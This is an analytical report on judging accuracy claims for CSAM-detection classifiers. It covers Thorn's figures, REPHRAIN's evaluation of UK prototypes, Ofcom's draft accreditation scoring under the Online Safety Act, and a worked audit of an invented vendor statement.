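Thorn sells its classifier as part of a product range called Safer. In an information sheet for AI companies, Thorn (2025) says one product provides "comprehensive detection of both known and novel CSAM". Nobody can test that claim without knowing what share of images "comprehensive" means. Even an exact recall figure for the product would not show how many new images its classifier finds, because the product also uses hash matching.

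Thorn says in its announcement of another product that it trained its models on confirmed abuse material, partly from reports to NCMEC. This training is a real advantage over using only adult pornography, but it doesn't show how well the models perform. It also complicates testing, because a custodian whose images come from the same reports may unknowingly test the classifier on pictures it was trained on.

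Thorn's *Safer impact report 2026* (2026) counts more than 3.84 million files that the software flagged as potential new CSAM. This count includes false alarms and leaves out everything the classifier missed. Lowering the classifier's threshold would increase the count.

A count is more useful when the number of scanned files is known too. Safe Online, which helped to fund the classifier, reports that it screened over 1.9 billion files and detected over 300,000 potential CSAM images. Even if every one of those flags was wrong, the false-positive rate $F$ could not have been much higher than

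$$F \le \frac{300{,}000}{1{,}900{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.016\%$$

This assumes that both counts cover the same files and that nearly all the files were harmless. At the 0.1% false-positive rate the European Commission gives for the classifier, it would have raised about 1.9 million false alarms, six times the total number of flags. Thorn's customers therefore probably used a stricter threshold. But an outsider can't calculate precision or recall from these counts, since the 300,000 flagged images could be nearly all CSAM or mostly family photographs.

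A buyer would need several more details to interpret Thorn's claim of 99% precision:

| Detail | Why it matters for "99% precision" |
|---|---|
| Origin of the test images | Images from the same series as the training data make the test easier |
| Types of negatives | Landscapes are easier to reject than family albums or adult pornography |
| Share of CSAM in the test set | Precision falls when CSAM is rarer in use |
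| Threshold, and recall at that threshold | A very strict setting could miss most CSAM |
| Number of flags | With 99 correct flags out of 100, true precision could be as low as 95% |
| Date and software version | An old test may include no AI-generated images |
| Who ran the test | A vendor can run several tests and publish the best |

Google's figure of 99.57%, for reported material that its software found first, doesn't give a buyer an error rate for the classifier either.

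### An independent evaluation of five prototypes

The British government's Safety Tech Challenge Fund paid for five prototype tools to detect or prevent CSAM in services with end-to-end encryption. The government asked REPHRAIN, a national research centre on privacy and online harm, to evaluate all five independently, according to REPHRAIN's *Safety Tech Challenge Fund*. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention Detection Tools in E2EE Environments*, by May-Chahal, De Cristofaro and colleagues, reports that the projects had five months. The evaluators had to consider known and new CSAM, as well as hash matching and AI.

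According to the security-research blog Bentham's Gaze, REPHRAIN published a draft of its criteria in March 2022, gave outsiders two weeks to comment, and issued a revised version in July. The evaluation report followed in February 2023. Publishing criteria before the results makes it harder to choose criteria that favour a particular tool, though two weeks is very little time for outside experts to respond.

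According to the blog, four of the five projects looked like client-side scanning, in which software checks a picture on the user's device before encryption. The fifth, DragonflAI, was billed as able to detect nudity and age together. An outsider could test nudity detection and age detection separately on lawful pictures, but could not test how they work together on CSAM.

REPHRAIN's criteria covered performance, fairness and maintenance, and included a human rights assessment tied to the planned use. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* summarises the researchers' finding that existing CSAM detection tools often perform worse for victims from under-represented backgrounds, largely because the training data lacks variety in ethnicity, gender and age. They also found that there are no diverse benchmark datasets, so nobody can properly compare tools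 or measure how their performance differs between groups. Safe Online gives no error rates, so a buyer can use the finding about victims to justify asking for results for each group, but not to choose between products.

The researchers also concluded that a test has to fit the tool's purpose. A tool that passes a test for forensic work may be unsuitable for private messages, where the images, the prevalence of illegal images and the consequences of a false alarm are different. Someone could also later repurpose a system built to protect children, for example to restrict free speech, and measuring the system's accuracy would not reveal this.

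"Independently evaluated" can also describe work that included no performance test. The government hired PUBLIC, a consultancy, to evaluate the fund's second round, which supported tools to counter the sharing of links to CSAM. *Safety Tech Challenge Fund 2 evaluation* drew on a review of the available evidence and interviews with officials and the three project teams. That is a reasonable way to judge a funding programme, but a vendor that cited it as proof of accuracy would be misleading its customers.

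### Ofcom's minimum standards

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can send a platform a Technology Notice. This order may require the platform to use accredited technology against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content, which includes CSAM. For CSEA content, the order can cover private messages. Ofcom, or someone it appoints, can accredit a product only if it meets minimum standards of accuracy.

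Ofcom consulted on those standards in *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024). One option was independent performance testing, in which Ofcom or a third party would run every product of the same type on the same dataset. The other was an audit of evidence that the developer submits. On 8 May 2026 Ofcom recommended the audit. It rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

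The government published the *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. The scoring rules below come from the May draft, in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026). Ministers could change the draft before approving it.

The draft has four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Each has several objectives, and the developer answers a set of questions on each objective. An assessor gives 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and nothing for missing or misleading evidence. If $k$ of $n$ answers earn 5 points and $m$ earn 1 point, the score is

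$$S = 100 \times \frac{5k + m}{5n}$$

To pass, a product needs at least 80 on the objective for performance metrics, 40 on every other objective, and 60 on each of the four principles. If all the remaining answers earn 1 point, this means top marks on three-quarters of the questions about performance metrics, a quarter of those on any other objective, and half of those on each principle. The overall score, a weighted average of the four principle scores, must also be at least 60, but this has no effect because any product with at least 60 on each principle already meets it.

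The score of 80 grades the developer's evidence, though it is easy to misread as a detection rate. The draft sets no minimum recall and no maximum false-positive rate. The developer must show that it has comprehensively evaluated the product using the false-positive rate and other suitable measures, that the product can detect the content, and that the results support the product's intended use. Two accredited classifiers could therefore have very different recall, so a buyer would still need to see each classifier's test results.

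The draft requires developers who have no access to the relevant data to provide what evidence they can on checks against human judgement, on bias and on data processing. If they can't, and the assessor accepts their reasons, those questions don't count towards the score.

This could have a large effect on fairness, which has only three objectives, covering bias, data processing and whether people can understand the software's decisions. Suppose each has four questions, and the assessor excuses the developer from all eight on bias and data processing. If two of the remaining answers get top marks and two have notable limitations, the score is exactly 60, and the product passes on fairness with no evidence that it works equally well for different children. The rule excludes fewer developers for obeying the law on possession, but it waives evidence of equal performance, which REPHRAIN's researchers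 found to be a weakness of existing tools.

There is no such allowance for performance metrics or dataset quality. A developer who had tested only on lawful stand-ins would probably struggle to show that a product detects CSAM, so most applicants will need results from a custodian.

### An audit compared with a test

An audit can uncover problems that a single test would miss, such as a developer having no plan for updates or never checking whether accuracy declines. But it relies on the developer's own measurements. In its reply to the consultation, Ofcom admits that even if it required everyone to use the same test database, it would have no straightforward way to know whether developers had run the tests honestly. They could process the images or the results in ways that inflated the score.

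If Ofcom or a third party ran the tests, developers would have far less opportunity to do this, but the test data would be difficult to obtain and maintain. Ofcom's *Annexes 11-14*, published with the consultation, discuss how a tester could obtain suitable illegal and harmless data, reduce the risk that developers had already used it, check its quality and keep it up to date. The National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads British police work against serious crime, told Ofcom that testing every product on the same datasets, including real CSAM, could build trust. It wanted the tests to include real, synthetic and partly synthetic images, and some whose origin nobody could determine. It also asked who would supply, check and lawfully store the images.

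Videntifier, which sells hash matching, suggested using named industry databases or a standard test database. Cyacomb, which had built one of the five prototypes, argued that the Act might allow Ofcom to accredit hash matching in general instead of each product separately. Ofcom replied that this could defeat the purpose of the standards, which are meant to establish that a particular developer has checked its product's accuracy. That reply is convincing because two products that use the same hash can have very different error rates if they handle input and output differently or are configured differently, for example with different thresholds.

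Google asked for flexibility over which measures to submit, and noted that figures for British users alone could be hard to produce. Ofcom agreed to accept evidence from other countries. X wanted continuous evaluation on its own platform, because results from hypothetical services might not apply there. Ofcom answered that when it accredits a product, it won't know which platform will use it, but that it may arrange a compatibility test before issuing a notice.

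In a related objection, the privacy groups Big Brother Watch, the Internet Society and the Open Rights Group wanted accreditation to include a human rights assessment, and the Internet Society cited REPHRAIN's framework as a model. Ofcom again prefers to leave this until it considers a notice for a particular service. That is logical, because a false alarm in a private chat has different consequences from one on a public page. But a product may already have official accreditation, and a developer relying on it, before anyone has assessed those consequences.

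Child-protection groups also emphasized different points. The Marie Collins Foundation, a charity for victims of online sexual abuse, praised Ofcom for treating terrorism and CSEA content separately. Chayn, which supports survivors of abuse, feared that the scheme would not prevent new cybersecurity risks for users.

Publishing the standards does not accredit any product. Ofcom's *Technology accreditation feasibility study report* explains that Ofcom needs to set up an accreditation scheme before it can issue these notices. Accreditation means only that Ofcom could consider requiring the product, and Ofcom says it is not an endorsement.

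Many platforms may also need a classifier sooner because of new codes of practice, which the government laid before Parliament on 16 November 2026. According to Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the codes recommend technology to detect previously unidentified CSAM. LBC's *Users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material* reports that this recommendation covers all file-sharing services and the largest social media platforms, and that Ofcom expects the measures to take effect from early 2027. Rani Govender of the NSPCC welcomed them and called for swift enforcement.

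These codes can recommend a kind of technology, whereas accreditation applies to individual products that a Technology Notice might require. Platforms may therefore choose unaccredited classifiers and rely mainly on the vendor's figures. However, Ofcom is considering directing certain services to use specific technologies and plans to consult on this in 2027, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*.

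The EU's temporary rules on message scanning also rely on companies' own error figures, which are no substitute for a common test.

### Checking one statement claim by claim

Suppose a vendor publishes this invented statement:

> Our classifier detects 98% of new CSAM, including AI-generated images, with a false-positive rate of 0.05%. It recognises abuse rather than nudity, and works equally well for all children. Independent experts have validated it, and it has stopped two million abuse images.

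An auditor with no access to CSAM can check some of this, provided the vendor lets them run the finished software.

| Claim | Check with lawful images or documents | Check that needs a custodian or platform |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate of 0.05% | Measure it for each kind of lawful image | Measure it on borderline images that only police and hotlines hold |
| Detects 98% of new CSAM | Ask for the counts behind the percentage | Measure recall on images that were new to the developer |
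| Includes AI-generated images | See whether harmless generated pictures cause false alarms | Measure recall by origin and generator |
| Recognises abuse, not nudity | Look for signs of reliance on nudity | Measure recall on CSAM with little or no nudity |
| Works equally well for all children | Compare false alarms between groups | Compare recall between groups |
| Independent experts validated it | Read their report and check the version | Confirm who ran the test and on what |
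| Stopped two million abuse images | Ask how many flags reviewers confirmed | Recheck a sample of the flagged images |

The auditor should first ask whether the vendor measured recall and the false-positive rate at the same threshold. The vendor should switch off any hash matching so that the test measures only the classifier.

At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, 100,000 independent lawful photographs should produce about 50 false alarms, and chance would rarely take the count outside a range of 36 to 64. Suppose the auditor gets these results, also invented:

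| Lawful pictures | Tested | Flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user photographs | 100,000 | 41 | 0.04% |
| Family and beach pictures of children | 20,000 | 130 | 0.65% |
| Adult pornography | 20,000 | 1,240 | 6.2% |

The vendor's figure holds for ordinary photographs, but the rate on pictures of children is 13 times as high. A service for sharing family albums should plan for the higher rate. The classifier left nearly 94% of the pornography unflagged, so nudity alone doesn't usually trigger it. But the auditor can't tell whether it would find an abuse image that contains no nudity.

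The auditor has to rely on a custodian's test for the 98% figure. If the figure comes from 49 detections in 50 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to nearly 100%, and it is wider if the images come from only a few series. The auditor should also ask when the custodian first received the images and when the developer stopped collecting training data, because "new" could mean only that the images were not on one hash list.

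The auditor also needs to know that the custodian tested the product now on sale. The auditor could score 1,000 harmless control pictures with that product, then give the pictures to the custodian. If the custodian's copy produces the same scores, it is probably the same version with the same image processing. This would address part of Ofcom's concern about honesty without anyone sending the auditor an illegal image.

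No one can currently verify some versions of these claims. Nobody has a random sample of all the new CSAM in circulation, so a custodian can measure recall only on material that somebody has already found. Custodians also can't verify the claim about all children where they hold too few images of a group to detect a difference. No test can establish recall on images from generators that don't exist yet.

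A claim such as "stopped two million abuse images" can be partly checked against records. A platform could report how many flags its reviewers confirmed, and an authorised person could recheck a sample. But removing an image from one service doesn't show that it has stopped circulating elsewhere, and no platform can see every copy.

A statement that an auditor could use would be longer and less impressive:

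> In June 2026, a named police force tested version 4.1 on 500 CSAM images it had received after we finished training. At a threshold of 0.92, the software flagged 410 of them, a recall of 82%, with an interval of 76% to 88% after allowing for images from the same series. At the same threshold, it flagged 41 of 100,000 ordinary photographs and 130 of 20,000 pictures of children.

The auditor could repeat the tests on lawful pictures and ask the police force to confirm the rest.
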